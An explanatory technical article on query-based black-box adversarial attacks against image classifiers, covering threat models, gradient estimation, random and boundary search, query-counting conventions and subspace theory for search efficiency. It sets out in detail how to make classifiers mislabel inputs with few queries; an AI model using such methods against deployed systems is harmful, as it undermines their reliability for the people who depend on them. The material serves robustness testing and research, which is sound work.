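# Query-based black-box attacks on classifiers: why their success depends on the kind of input

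## What a query-based attack is and how its success is measured

A query-based black-box attack tests how easily small changes to an input can make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker starts with an input that the classifier labels correctly, changes it slightly, submits the changed version, and uses the classifier's output to choose the next change. The search ends when the label is wrong or the attacker runs out of queries. "Black-box" means that the attacker works only from the model's outputs.

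A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually chooses among 1,000 classes. The classifier computes a number for each class, called the class score, and outputs the class with the highest score as the label. A photograph of a cat might get 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "fox" and 0.10 for "dog", so the label is "cat".

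An adversarial example is an input that has been altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although its correct label has not changed. The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest alteration allowed. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a study of black-box attacks on hardened image models, states that every input within the budget must keep its original true label. Otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog and count the answer "dog" as an error.

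### Norms and budgets

Most budgets for images use a norm, a formula that turns a list of pixel changes into one size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The following example compares two ways of altering a grey image of three pixels with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

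| Change to the three pixels | Altered image | l-infinity norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05, −0.05, +0.05 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.087 |
| +0.08, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

An l-infinity budget of 0.05 allows the first change but not the second, while an l2 budget of 0.08 allows only the second. An l-infinity budget therefore suits faint changes spread over the whole image, and an l2 budget allows a strong change in a few places.

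The gap widens with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for the image classifier ResNet-50, holds 150,528 numbers, and changing each of them by 0.05 gives an l2 norm of about 19. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used random-search attack, used budgets of 0.05 in l-infinity and 5 in l2. A perturbation that changes every number by 0.05 stays within the l-infinity budget but is almost four times the l2 budget, so a tester can infer little about an attack's success rate under one norm from its success rate under the other.

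A budget can limit how much of the image changes instead of how much each pixel changes. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of an image with thin opaque rectangles and limits their area, nominally to 1% or 2% of the picture. Pixels inside the rectangles can take any colour.

### What the attacker sees and wants

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's knowledge, access and goal. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by threat model. Some attackers see every class score, some see the scores of the top few classes, and some see only the predicted label. Attackers also differ in the data and ready-made models they start with, and in how freely they can query. A malware author may be unable to query the victim's detector beforehand, while someone who holds an encrypted copy of a model on their own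 hardware can query it as often as they like. Most tests fall between these extremes and set a query budget, the maximum number of queries the attacker may make, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) writes as Q.

A score-based attack uses class scores, while a decision-based attack uses only labels. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, put strong score-based attacks at dozens of queries per image and decision-based attacks at thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the upper end for decision-based attacks at tens of thousands. Decision-based attacks need more queries because a label changes only when the input crosses into another class, whereas a score usually changes a little with every change to the input, so nearly every query gives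 information about whether the change helped.

The attacker's goal matters about as much. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular class the attacker chose in advance. Gupta and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 at the 1% area setting with a limit of 5,000 query rounds, and succeeded on 90.0% of images in untargeted attacks and 20.2% in targeted ones.

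A success rate therefore means little without the threat model it was measured under. For example, when Suya and colleagues gave an older attack the same kind of substitute models that a newer one relied on, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

### The attack as a minimisation

Let x be the original input, y its correct class, x′ the altered input, and f_k(x′) the score of class k. The margin loss is the true class's score minus the best other score:

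$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')$$

For the cat photograph it is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Suppose a change to the image moves the scores to 0.45 for "cat", 0.40 for "fox" and 0.15 for "dog". The label is still "cat", but the margin has dropped to 0.05 and the attacker knows that the change was a good one. Once the margin is negative the label is wrong. The untargeted attack is then a constrained minimisation:

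$$\min_{x'} L(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x' \in [0,1]^d$$

Here p specifies the norm, d is the number of values in the input, and the last condition keeps x′ a valid image. The attacker does not need to find the true minimum and can stop as soon as the loss is negative. In a targeted attack with chosen class t, the loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t.

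Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, reduce the standard score-based attack to a short loop. The attacker generates a candidate within the perturbation budget, queries the classifier with it, and keeps it only if its margin is lower than the best so far. The loop repeats until the margin turns negative or the queries run out. Nearly all the ingenuity in these attacks goes into generating candidates.

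An attacker who sees only labels cannot see the margin. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, states the decision-based problem the other way round, as minimising the distance between x′ and x on the condition that the classifier gets x′ wrong. The search starts from an input the classifier already gets wrong and tries to bring it close to x.

### The main families and where they came from

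Gradient estimation imitates what an attacker with full access would do. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, and anyone holding the model's parameters can compute it. A black-box attacker adds a small random step μu to the input, where u is a direction and μ a step length, and queries to see how far the loss moves:

$$g = \frac{L(x + \mu u) - L(x)}{\mu}\, u$$

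One such estimate is very noisy. The attacker averages many of them and then moves the input against the result.

Random search proposes a random change, keeps it if the loss improves, and repeats. It does not use the gradient, so it also works on models that have no useful gradient, such as decision trees. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace the method to Rastrigin in 1963 and distinguish it from drawing independent random perturbations within the budget. In random search, each accepted change is the starting point for the next, so small gains accumulate.

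Boundary-following attacks need only the classifier's predicted labels. They start from a heavily altered input that the classifier gets wrong. They then move it back towards the original while keeping it on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes.

The remaining family of attacks starts from a substitute model that the attacker trains or downloads. The attacker uses the substitute's gradients to compute adversarial examples, then submits them to the real target. Hybrid attacks use the substitute only to pick a good starting point or promising directions, then query the target as usual.

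These attacks all appeared within about three years. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) names the attack that began each line. In the local substitute model attack (2017), the attacker labelled training data with the target's answers and trained a copy on it. ZOO (2017) estimated gradients from scores, one input coordinate at a time. The Boundary Attack (2018) needed only labels. Work on score-based attacks then focused on using fewer queries. NES (2018) estimated gradients along random directions instead of single coordinates. Bandits (2019) used the fact that gradients tend to be similar between neighbouring pixels and between successive steps of an attack. The Square Attack (November 2019) searched randomly over square patches.

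Dashtbani and colleagues later ran several of these attacks on the same ResNet-50, with the same 1,000 images and an l-infinity budget of 0.05. Successful attacks took 1,406 queries on average for NES, 428 for Bandits and 74 for the Square Attack, with success rates above 99% for all three. The Square Attack thus needed about a nineteenth as many queries as NES, though the two methods are only a year or so apart. The next jump came from hybrid attacks, which use substitute models to guide their queries. Zheng and colleagues find that the best score-based attacks since 2022 have been hybrids, as is the best decision-based attack in their benchmark.

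### Two meanings of "transfer"

An adversarial example transfers when an input made to fool one model also fools another, and substitute-model attacks depend on this. An attack method transfers when an algorithm devised for one kind of input, such as photographs, also works on another, such as recorded speech. Either kind of transfer can occur without the other. An altered photograph can fool several image classifiers even though the algorithm that produced it fails on audio, and an algorithm can work on both photographs and audio even if none of its outputs fools a second model.

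An attack method can be hard to move to a new kind of input because the classifier may process the input before passing it to the model. Ordinary image classifiers mostly avoid this difficulty, since the model receives pixel values more or less as the attacker sets them. But a speech classifier may first convert the sound wave into a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment, and a malware detector may first reduce a file to a list of program properties. The step that turns a raw input into the numbers the model receives is called the feature extractor.

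### Counting successes and queries

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds an adversarial example within the budgets. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack on those 800 succeeds on 600. The success rate is 75% and the robust accuracy is 20%. They don't add up to 100% because the success rate excludes the 200 images that the classifier mislabeled before the attack.

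Robust accuracy is strictly defined over every permitted perturbation, and no attack tries them all. Djilani and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is intractable in general, so an attack gives only an upper bound. The 20% above means "at most 20%", and a better attack may lower it. A failed search also doesn't prove that an input is safe, because black-box attacks generally aren't guaranteed to find an adversarial example even where one exists (*Contract And Conquer*, 2026).

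Query counts need more careful interpretation than success rates. Their mean and median often differ widely because a few difficult inputs take up most of the queries. On ResNet-50, the Square Attack's mean was 73 queries and its median was 11. On another image classifier, VGG-16, the mean was 31 and the median was 1, so the attack's starting pattern already fooled the classifier on at least half the images. Zheng and colleagues found that the difficult images tend to lie far from the decision boundary, regardless of the attack.

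Andriushchenko and colleagues average the number of queries over successful attacks only, while Gupta and colleagues include failed attacks and count each one as having used the full query limit. Both conventions are common, and both can be misleading.

Leaving failed attacks out of the mean query count can make a defended model look easier to attack. Dashtbani and colleagues tested a defence that multiplies the model's raw scores by a random factor at each query, which keeps the label intact but scrambles the scores the attacker relies on. Against the undefended ResNet-50, the Square Attack succeeded on every image, with a mean of 74 queries. Against the strongest setting of the defence, it succeeded on 48.52% of images, and the mean fell to 13.76 because it included only successful attacks, which needed few queries. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the limit, raises the mean to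 about 5,150.

Including failed attacks in the mean number of rounds makes it depend on an arbitrary round limit. When Gupta and colleagues doubled the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 rounds in the untargeted ResNet-50 test, the success rate rose only from 90.0% to 92.8%, but the mean rose from 1,045 to 1,469. Failed attacks account for 720 of those 1,469 rounds.

Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. Under an l2 budget on the classifier Inception v3, the Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and an older method, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and the Square Attack on 7.1%, so the Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA's did not. When Andriushchenko and colleagues recomputed the averages on the images that every attack in the comparison had broken, the Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. A mean query count can be interpreted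 only alongside the success rate, the query limit and the rule for counting failures.

Even with the counting settled, results for a single algorithm vary widely. The Square Attack broke the ordinary ResNet-50 on every image with a median of 11 queries. When Djilani and colleagues ran it against a ResNet-50 hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), it succeeded on 16.05% of images. Against Swin-L, a much larger hardened model, it succeeded on 8.65%. Their test was stricter, with 1,000 queries and an l-infinity budget of 4/255, about a third of the 0.05 in the earlier result. That explains only part of the gap, because at the same small budget the attack still broke more than 40% of images on an undefended ResNet-50.

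## Estimating the cost of a search from its dimension and direction

The Square Attack uses a median of 11 queries on the ordinary ResNet-50, which can test only a tiny part of the ways an image's 150,528 numbers might change. The changes it tries must therefore be much more likely than average to matter. How much more likely depends largely on the dimension of the search space and the share of the classifier's gradient that lies inside it.

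### How well a few queries estimate the gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current input. Suppose the attacker tries only changes from a k-dimensional subspace, which means every change is a weighted sum of k fixed patterns. For small changes, the classifier's scores then reveal only the part of g that lies in the subspace. Write g_V for that part, the projection of g onto the subspace. The gradient share is

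$$s = \frac{\|g_V\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

It is 1 if the subspace contains the whole gradient, and 0 if the gradient is perpendicular to it.

The attacker picks q random directions u₁, …, u_q in the subspace, each of length one and all perpendicular to one another. A small step along each direction gives the slope of the loss, u_i·g, for one query per direction and one at the unchanged input. The estimate is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its slope:

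$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{q} (u_i \cdot g)\, u_i$$

A short step against ĝ lowers the loss in proportion to the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. Because the directions are perpendicular, ĝ·g and ‖ĝ‖² both equal the sum of the squared slopes, so

$$\cos^2(\hat g, g) = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{(u_i \cdot g)^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

If the attacker tried all k perpendicular directions, this sum would be exactly s, by Pythagoras. The directions are random, so each contributes s/k on average, and q of them contribute

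$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(\hat g, g)] = s \cdot \frac{q}{k}$$

Many attacks draw their directions independently without making them perpendicular. For these attacks, *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives a closely related measure of accuracy, sq/(k + q − 1) in the notation used here. With 100 queries in 2,352 dimensions, this differs from the formula for perpendicular directions by about 4%. The difference only becomes large when q approaches k.

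When the search covers the full space, k = d and s = 1, so the expected squared cosine is q/d. For d = 150,528 and q = 100, that is 0.00066. The corresponding cosine is about 0.026, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient.

Searching a smaller subspace takes fewer queries only when the subspace is aligned with the gradient, so that s is larger than k/d. A random k-dimensional subspace holds a share of only k/d of the gradient on average, and putting s = k/d into the formula gives q/d again. The attacker has fewer directions to try, but each is on average no more informative than before. If k = 2,352, which is one sixty-fourth of d, and s = 0.5, then 100 queries give a squared cosine of 0.021 and a cosine of about 0.146. An attacker in the full space would need 3,200 queries for an estimate that good.

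An attacker who sees only labels can do nearly as well per query, provided the input sits right on the decision boundary. There a small step shows on which side of the boundary it lands, which is the sign of the slope without its size. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, proved that for very small steps the expected cosine is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g, g)] = c\,\sqrt{s\,\frac{q}{k}}$$

with c between 2/π and 1. In high dimensions c is about 0.80, so losing the sizes of the slopes costs only about a third of the squared cosine. That is far too little to explain why decision-based attacks need thousands of queries where score-based ones need dozens. A likelier reason is the distance they have to cover. The attack of Li and colleagues starts from an image of another class and works its way towards the original, spending 100 queries on a fresh gradient estimate at every stop.

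Li and colleagues also measured the share s in a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full space. The projection had half the gradient's length, so s was 0.25. By the formula, this doubles the cosine from 0.02 to 0.04. Their text gives about 0.06, which is more than their own theorem allows for these values. They counted an attack as successful when the adversarial image came within a mean squared error of 0.001 of the original, an l2 distance of about 12. After 10,000 queries against ResNet-18, HopSkipJump, a boundary-following attack that samples the full space, had succeeded on 50% of image pairs, compared with 74% to 76% when it was confined to each of three aligned subspaces.

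### From the estimate to a query count

A subspace also limits how far the attacker must move the input. Suppose the classifier is locally linear, meaning that its gradient is constant over the region the attack explores. Let r be the margin loss divided by ‖g‖, which is then the distance from the input to the decision boundary. A perturbation v inside the subspace lowers the margin by at most ‖v‖·‖g_V‖, or ‖v‖·‖g‖·√s. The shortest perturbation in the subspace that reaches the boundary therefore has length

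$$\|v\|_{\min} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{s}}$$

Even in an aligned subspace, the perturbation has to be longer than the best one in the full space. With s = 0.5, it has to be 1.41 times as long.

The two results together give a query count. An attacker who moves the full l2 budget ε against the estimated gradient crosses the boundary if the cosine is at least r/ε. Setting the expected squared cosine equal to (r/ε)² and solving for the number of queries gives

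$$Q \approx \frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \qquad \text{provided } \frac{r}{\sqrt{s}} \le \varepsilon$$

The table works this out for an input at distance 0.5 from the boundary, under l2 budgets of 5 and 3.

| Search space | k | s | Cosine from 100 queries | Shortest perturbation | Queries, budget 5 | Queries, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 150,528 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.50 | 1,505 | 4,181 |
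| Random subspace | 2,352 | 1/64 | 0.026 | 4.00 | 1,505 | impossible |
| Aligned subspace | 2,352 | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.146 | 0.71 | 47 | 131 |

At the larger budget, searching the random subspace takes at least as many queries as searching the full space. At the smaller budget, the subspace contains no adversarial example. A tester who saw the subspace attack fail there might conclude that the model was robust, even though an adversarial example lay 0.5 from the input.

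Random search never computes ĝ, but its progress also depends on k/s. A random direction in the subspace has a slope of typical size ‖g‖·√(s/k), so each accepted change can gain roughly that much per unit of length. For both kinds of attack, the formula assumes a constant gradient and straight-line distance. Real classifiers are curved, so the gradient changes as the input moves and the attacker has to estimate it again. Under an l-infinity budget, the largest possible drop in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so s is only a rough guide.

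Cheng and colleagues tested how much of the saving remains in practice. They ran the same gradient-estimation attack with and without a 7,500-dimensional subspace, in which each random value is copied over a block of neighbouring pixels. On ResNet-50 the subspace has a twentieth of the full dimension, which alone would predict a much larger saving, but the mean number of queries fell only from 673 to 429. On VGG-16 it fell from 749 to 372. Part of the shortfall arises because the attack used 50 queries on each step however good the estimate was. The rest is consistent with the subspace containing only a modest part of the gradient.

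A substitute model's gradient is the extreme case of an aligned search space: a single direction, so k = 1 and s is the square of its cosine with the true gradient. An attacker would need 376 random queries in the full space to match a cosine of 0.05. Cheng and colleagues worked out when to mix the substitute's gradient with random directions and when to use it alone. For d = 150,528 and 50 queries per step, using the substitute's gradient alone is best once its cosine exceeds about 0.026.

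With ResNet-152 as the substitute, the mean number of queries needed to attack ResNet-50 fell from 673 to 265, and adding the 7,500-dimensional subspace reduced it to 232. The similarity between the two models presumably helped. On Inception v3, which is less similar to the substitute, the same additions reduced the mean from 1,309 to 745 and then to 649. The substitute's gradient was most useful at the start of an attack and became less useful as the input moved. This helps explain why the best recent attacks combine a substitute with continued queries to the target.

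*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) extends the calculation to attacks that receive only labels and use several substitute models. It handles the substitutes' gradients separately from random directions, because random directions all have similar cosines with the true gradient, while the substitutes' cosines are unknown and may differ widely. *Subspace Attack* (2019) measured alignment directly by projecting the target's true gradients onto subspaces spanned by other networks' gradients and onto random subspaces. The gradient-based subspaces captured more of the target's gradient, and attacks confined to them failed less often.

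### Which subspaces contain adversarial examples

The √s rule is exact only for a linear classifier. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) extends it to classifiers with curved boundaries. In the paper's setting, the classifier labels an input x positive if f(x) > 0 and negative otherwise, and the attacker tries to turn positives into negatives. The fooling rate of a subspace is the share of positive inputs that some perturbation in the subspace, of l2 length at most ε, can push across the boundary.

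Their central definition is the adversarially viable subspace. A subspace is (α, δ)-viable if, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of positive inputs, the projection of the gradient onto it has at least α times the gradient's length. Equivalently, the gradient share s is at least α² for at least that fraction of positive inputs. A subspace perpendicular to the gradient is not viable for any α. If the classifier is linear, no perturbation within such a subspace would change the label, however large it is.

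Their lemma on random subspaces makes the earlier average into a guarantee. A uniformly random k-dimensional subspace is (α, δ)-viable with

$$\alpha = \sqrt{k/d} - t, \qquad \delta = 2e^{-t^2 d/2}$$

for any t between 0 and √(k/d). Take the random subspace from the table, with √(k/d) = 0.125, and let t = 0.01. Then α is 0.115 and δ about 0.001, so the projection almost never falls far below its expected length. In high dimensions a random subspace is reliably mediocre. This explains how attacks can succeed in randomly chosen coordinates when the budget is generous. Dohmatob and colleagues cite the case of SimBA, which changed as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet image and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

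The theorem on gradient eigen-subspaces concerns a better choice. Scale the gradient at each input x to length one and call it η(x). Averaging the matrix ηηᵀ over the positive inputs gives a d-by-d matrix, whose eigenvectors are the directions that the gradients share, ordered by how much of the gradients' squared length they hold. Let s_k be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. Then the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors is (α, δ)-viable with

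$$\delta = \frac{1 - s_k}{1 - \alpha^2} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha < \sqrt{s_k}$$

The guarantee holds because the average gradient share of this subspace equals s_k and no single share can exceed 1, so a high average limits how many inputs can have a low share. If s_k is 0.9, at least 80% of inputs have a share of 0.5 or more. If s_k is 0.5, the guarantee is much weaker, ensuring only that at least 44% of inputs have a share of 0.1 or more.

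The paper mistakenly calls the matrix a covariance matrix, and in one experiment it subtracts the mean gradient before computing the matrix, but the proof works only if the mean is left in. For a linear classifier, every η is the same vector and one direction contains the entire gradient at every input, so subtracting the mean would leave a matrix of zeros.

Viability leads to a lower bound on the fooling rate under two assumptions. One is that the gradient is strong: its length is at least β on all but a fraction γ of positive inputs. The other limits curvature: the gradient changes by at most H times the distance moved. Then, for any budget ε up to αβ/H,

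$$\text{average fooling rate} \ \ge\ \Pr\!\left(r(X) \le \frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\right) - \delta - \gamma$$

where r(X) is f divided by the length of its gradient at a random positive input X. Apart from the factor of 2, which pays for curvature, this is the linear rule: the subspace reaches inputs whose distance to the boundary is at most about α times the budget. A matching upper bound holds when f is convex. If the projection never exceeds α times the gradient's length, then no attacker in the subspace can fool more inputs than the share with r(X) ≤ αε.

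They prove a version without the factor of 2 for classifiers whose gradient hardly changes nearby, such as very wide networks with random weights. If the gradient changes by at most θ there, the proof multiplies ε by α − θ/β. The printed theorem has 1 − θ/(αβ) instead, which can't be right, because for a linear classifier it would make every viable subspace as good as the full space.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the bounds on small problems with three classifiers. Two were two-layer networks with 784 inputs and simulated data, one with random weights and the other with only its output layer trained. The third was LeNet, an early convolutional network, trained to separate handwritten 0s from 8s. They attacked in random subspaces of various dimensions, and the measured fooling rates always exceeded the bounds. They also computed the top eigenvector from 1,000 gradients and added a scaled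 copy of it to every input in a separate test set. Its eigenvalue was far larger than the others, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget.

These results concern whether adversarial examples exist in a subspace. The fooling rate is defined for the best possible attacker, and the random-subspace experiments used an attack with direct access to the model's gradient. A high fooling rate is therefore little guide to how many queries a black-box search would need. To estimate that number, the tester still needs k as well as s.

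Another of their theorems shows that curvature can also help the attacker. Suppose positive inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. A step of 0.2 in any fixed direction then moves at least 98% of them outside the ball, because in so many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. A random direction is enough, even though the gradient's component along it has, on average, only 1/784 of the gradient's squared length. The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, which aren't spread evenly through a region of pixel space, but it shows that a small s doesn't guarantee safety.

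### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Researchers often explain efficient attacks by saying that adversarial perturbations are low-dimensional. The term "low-dimensional" can refer to three different properties, only one of which indicates where an attacker should search.

One concerns the smallest perturbation at a single input. A classifier with C classes has C scores, and the gradients of those scores form the rows of a C-by-d matrix called the Jacobian. If the classifier is locally linear, the shortest way to make class j overtake the true class y is to move along the difference between two of those rows:

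$$v^* = \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w, \qquad w = \nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f_y(x)$$

So v* lies in the span of the Jacobian's rows, which has at most C dimensions (1,000 for an ImageNet model, compared with 150,528 for the input). The same argument applies to any differentiable classifier with few classes, whatever its input. A two-class malware detector and a two-class photograph classifier both have a span of at most two dimensions, so this property can't explain why an attack works on one kind of input and fails on another. It also doesn't help in planning a black-box search, because finding the span requires finding the gradients.

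A second property is that the gradients at many inputs share a few directions. The eigenvalue sum s_k measures this. This sharing does save queries, because an attacker can choose the subspace before seeing any input and reuse it on every one. The amount of sharing depends on both the data and the model, so it can differ between domains.

A tester with access to the model can estimate s, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the proposed search space, by projecting gradients from held-out inputs onto that space and averaging the shares. A tester who sees only scores can use the method that Cheng and colleagues use to estimate a gradient's length. The squared length of the gradient inside a k-dimensional space is about k times the mean squared slope along random directions in it. Dividing the estimate for the search space by the estimate for the full space gives an estimate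 of s. Cheng and colleagues used 10 slopes per estimate, which leaves a relative error of around 45% in the squared length. Using 100 slopes would reduce the error to about 14%.

The third property is the rank of a perturbation when its pixels are arranged as a matrix. A singular value decomposition expresses one colour channel as a weighted sum of patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The weights are called singular values, and the rank is the number of nonzero weights. Low rank is a poor indicator of shared directions across images. Perturbations that each change one pixel, at a different place in every image, have rank 1, yet over many images they span the whole space. Adding the same thin diagonal line to every image uses a single shared direction, although the line's matrix has full rank.

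### Testing a low-rank explanation

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that perturbations are inherently low-rank and use this to speed up black-box attacks. Their proof is the Jacobian argument above. They extend it to attacks that take many gradient steps, since each step lies in a span of at most C dimensions. But the Jacobian changes as the input moves, so successive steps can lie in different spans, and their sum need not lie in any of them.

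Their measurements concern matrix rank. They attacked 1,000 images for each of several models and recorded the relative change in the images' singular values. About 70% of the changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. This is weak evidence that the perturbations have low rank. Mirroring an image left to right leaves all its singular values unchanged, but the difference between the two images can have high rank. Also, a very small perturbation can't change any singular value much, whatever the perturbation's rank.

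Their reconstruction test is more direct. They computed perturbations with C&W, an attack that uses the model's gradients to look for the smallest l2 change, and rebuilt each one from only the top 20% of its singular values. The median l2 norm was 2.27 for the original perturbations and 2.44 for the rebuilt ones. Dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so they must then have lengthened the rebuilt ones, presumably until each fooled the model, though the paper does not describe how. If so, the √s rule implies that the top fifth of the singular values held about (2.27/2.44)², or 87%, of the perturbation's squared length.

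That is real structure, but less than it sounds, because even in a large square matrix of random noise, the top fifth of the singular values accounts for about 54% of the sum of their squares. The saving in dimension is also modest. A 224-by-224 matrix of rank 45 takes 18,135 numbers to specify, 36% of the original 50,176.

The attack by Liu and colleagues relies on shared gradient directions instead. They compute the gradients of a reference model, DenseNet-121, on 9,000 auxiliary images and weight the gradients towards the regions that matter most to the model's decision. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and rebuilds it, on the weighted gradients so that it learns what they have in common. The attacker draws random codes and uses the decoder to turn them into full-size perturbations, which need not have low matrix rank.

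The gains vary, and some are large. The table gives median l2 distances for ordinary and restricted attacks, where a smaller distance means a stronger attack. The restricted figures are for one of the four weighting methods, which gave similar results.

| Attack | Images and model | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| HopSkipJump | CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 |
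| HopSkipJump | Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Bandits | ImageNet | 10.55 | 4.00 |
| Bandits | CUB-200 | 11.18 | 2.73 |

Restricting a search can't create a shorter adversarial perturbation than the full space contains. The ordinary attacks must therefore have stopped well short of the best perturbation, even though Liu and colleagues ran them until they were close to converging. The restriction improves the search itself. On CUB-200, ordinary HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to reduce robust accuracy to 66% at an l2 budget of 2, while the restricted version needed fewer than 1,000. The advantage also held on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where the median distance fell from 2.95 to 0.88.

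Liu and colleagues attribute the especially large gain on CUB-200 to its narrow subject matter. They argue that a model that only has to tell birds apart relies on fewer features, so its perturbations have lower rank. But Stanford Cars is just as narrow, with 196 classes of car, and it shows the smallest gain in the table. Liu and colleagues did not include it in their singular-value analysis. A better test of their explanation would be the gradient share of the learned search space on each dataset, which they do not report.

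The experiments with different auxiliary images are more informative. Against a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200 from scratch, ordinary HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 1.81. The restricted attack reached 0.58 with auxiliary images from ImageNet and 0.75 with photographs of faces. Faces gave most of the improvement even though they have little in common with birds, so much of what the autoencoder learns must be common to gradients on photographs in general. Some of the benefit may not come from learning, because a decoder that enlarges a small grid tends to produce smooth patterns even without training. The ablation did not include an untrained decoder or plain enlargement for comparison.

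How well the auxiliary images match the target still matters. On the vision transformer, replacing ImageNet images with Caltech-101, another general collection, raised the restricted attack's median from 1.07 to 1.35. The choice of reference model mattered less, with medians between 1.24 and 1.43 for three networks.

Liu and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, the standard way to extract the directions that a set of vectors shares, and it did about as well as the ordinary attack. They conclude that a linear method can't capture the structure of the gradients. But they extracted 9,024 components from one gradient for each of 9,000 images. Those gradients span at most 9,000 directions, so the analysis discarded nothing and kept the noise along with the shared structure. Li and colleagues used gradients from 280,000 images, averaged over five models, and kept 9,408 components.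 Their linear subspace was one of the three that raised HopSkipJump's success rate at 10,000 queries from 50% to about 75%. The theorem on eigen-subspaces assumes that the attacker knows the true shared directions. A subspace estimated from too few gradients can contain a much smaller share of the gradient at a new image than at the images used to build it.

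## Choosing a search space for images

An attacker who cannot see a classifier's gradient has to guess the directions along which it has large components. For photographs, researchers have tried smooth patterns, blocky patterns, the directions in which data vary most, and directions learned from other models. Smooth and blocky patterns both rely on neighbouring pixels usually having similar colours.

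### Low frequencies

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites each colour channel of an image as a weighted sum of cosine waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. For a 224 × 224 image, an attacker who keeps only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction is left with 28 × 28 waves per channel. With three channels, that makes 2,352 dimensions, one sixty-fourth of the full space.

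Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, took the idea of searching low frequencies from image compression. JPEG can discard much of an image's high-frequency content because most of what identifies a picture lies in the low frequencies. They reasoned that a network trained on photographs probably learns to respond to those frequencies. As a first check, they added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 images and counted how often ResNet-50 changed its label. The label changed most often with noise from about the lowest eighth of the frequencies and least often with noise from the full space.

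Another of their experiments gives a rough value for the gradient share s. They ran C&W, which uses the model's gradients, in the full space and again in the 2,352-dimensional one. It succeeded on every image both times, but the mean squared error was 2.5 times higher in the smaller space. By the √s rule, s is about 0.4, compared with 0.016 for a random subspace of that size. The attack began to fail in even smaller spaces, succeeding on 95.5% of images with 588 dimensions and 56% with 147.

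With s at 0.4, the formula predicts about 26 times fewer queries, but the measured reduction was only two- to fourfold. The median fell from 4,020 queries to 1,128 for the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, and from 22,389 to 12,444 for targeted NES, which uses scores. The NES version kept half the frequencies in each direction, so the dimension fell only fourfold and the formula predicts at most a fourfold reduction. Part of the Boundary Attack's reduction came from the modified version using one query per step instead of the original's two. Counted in steps, the reduction is about 1.8-fold.

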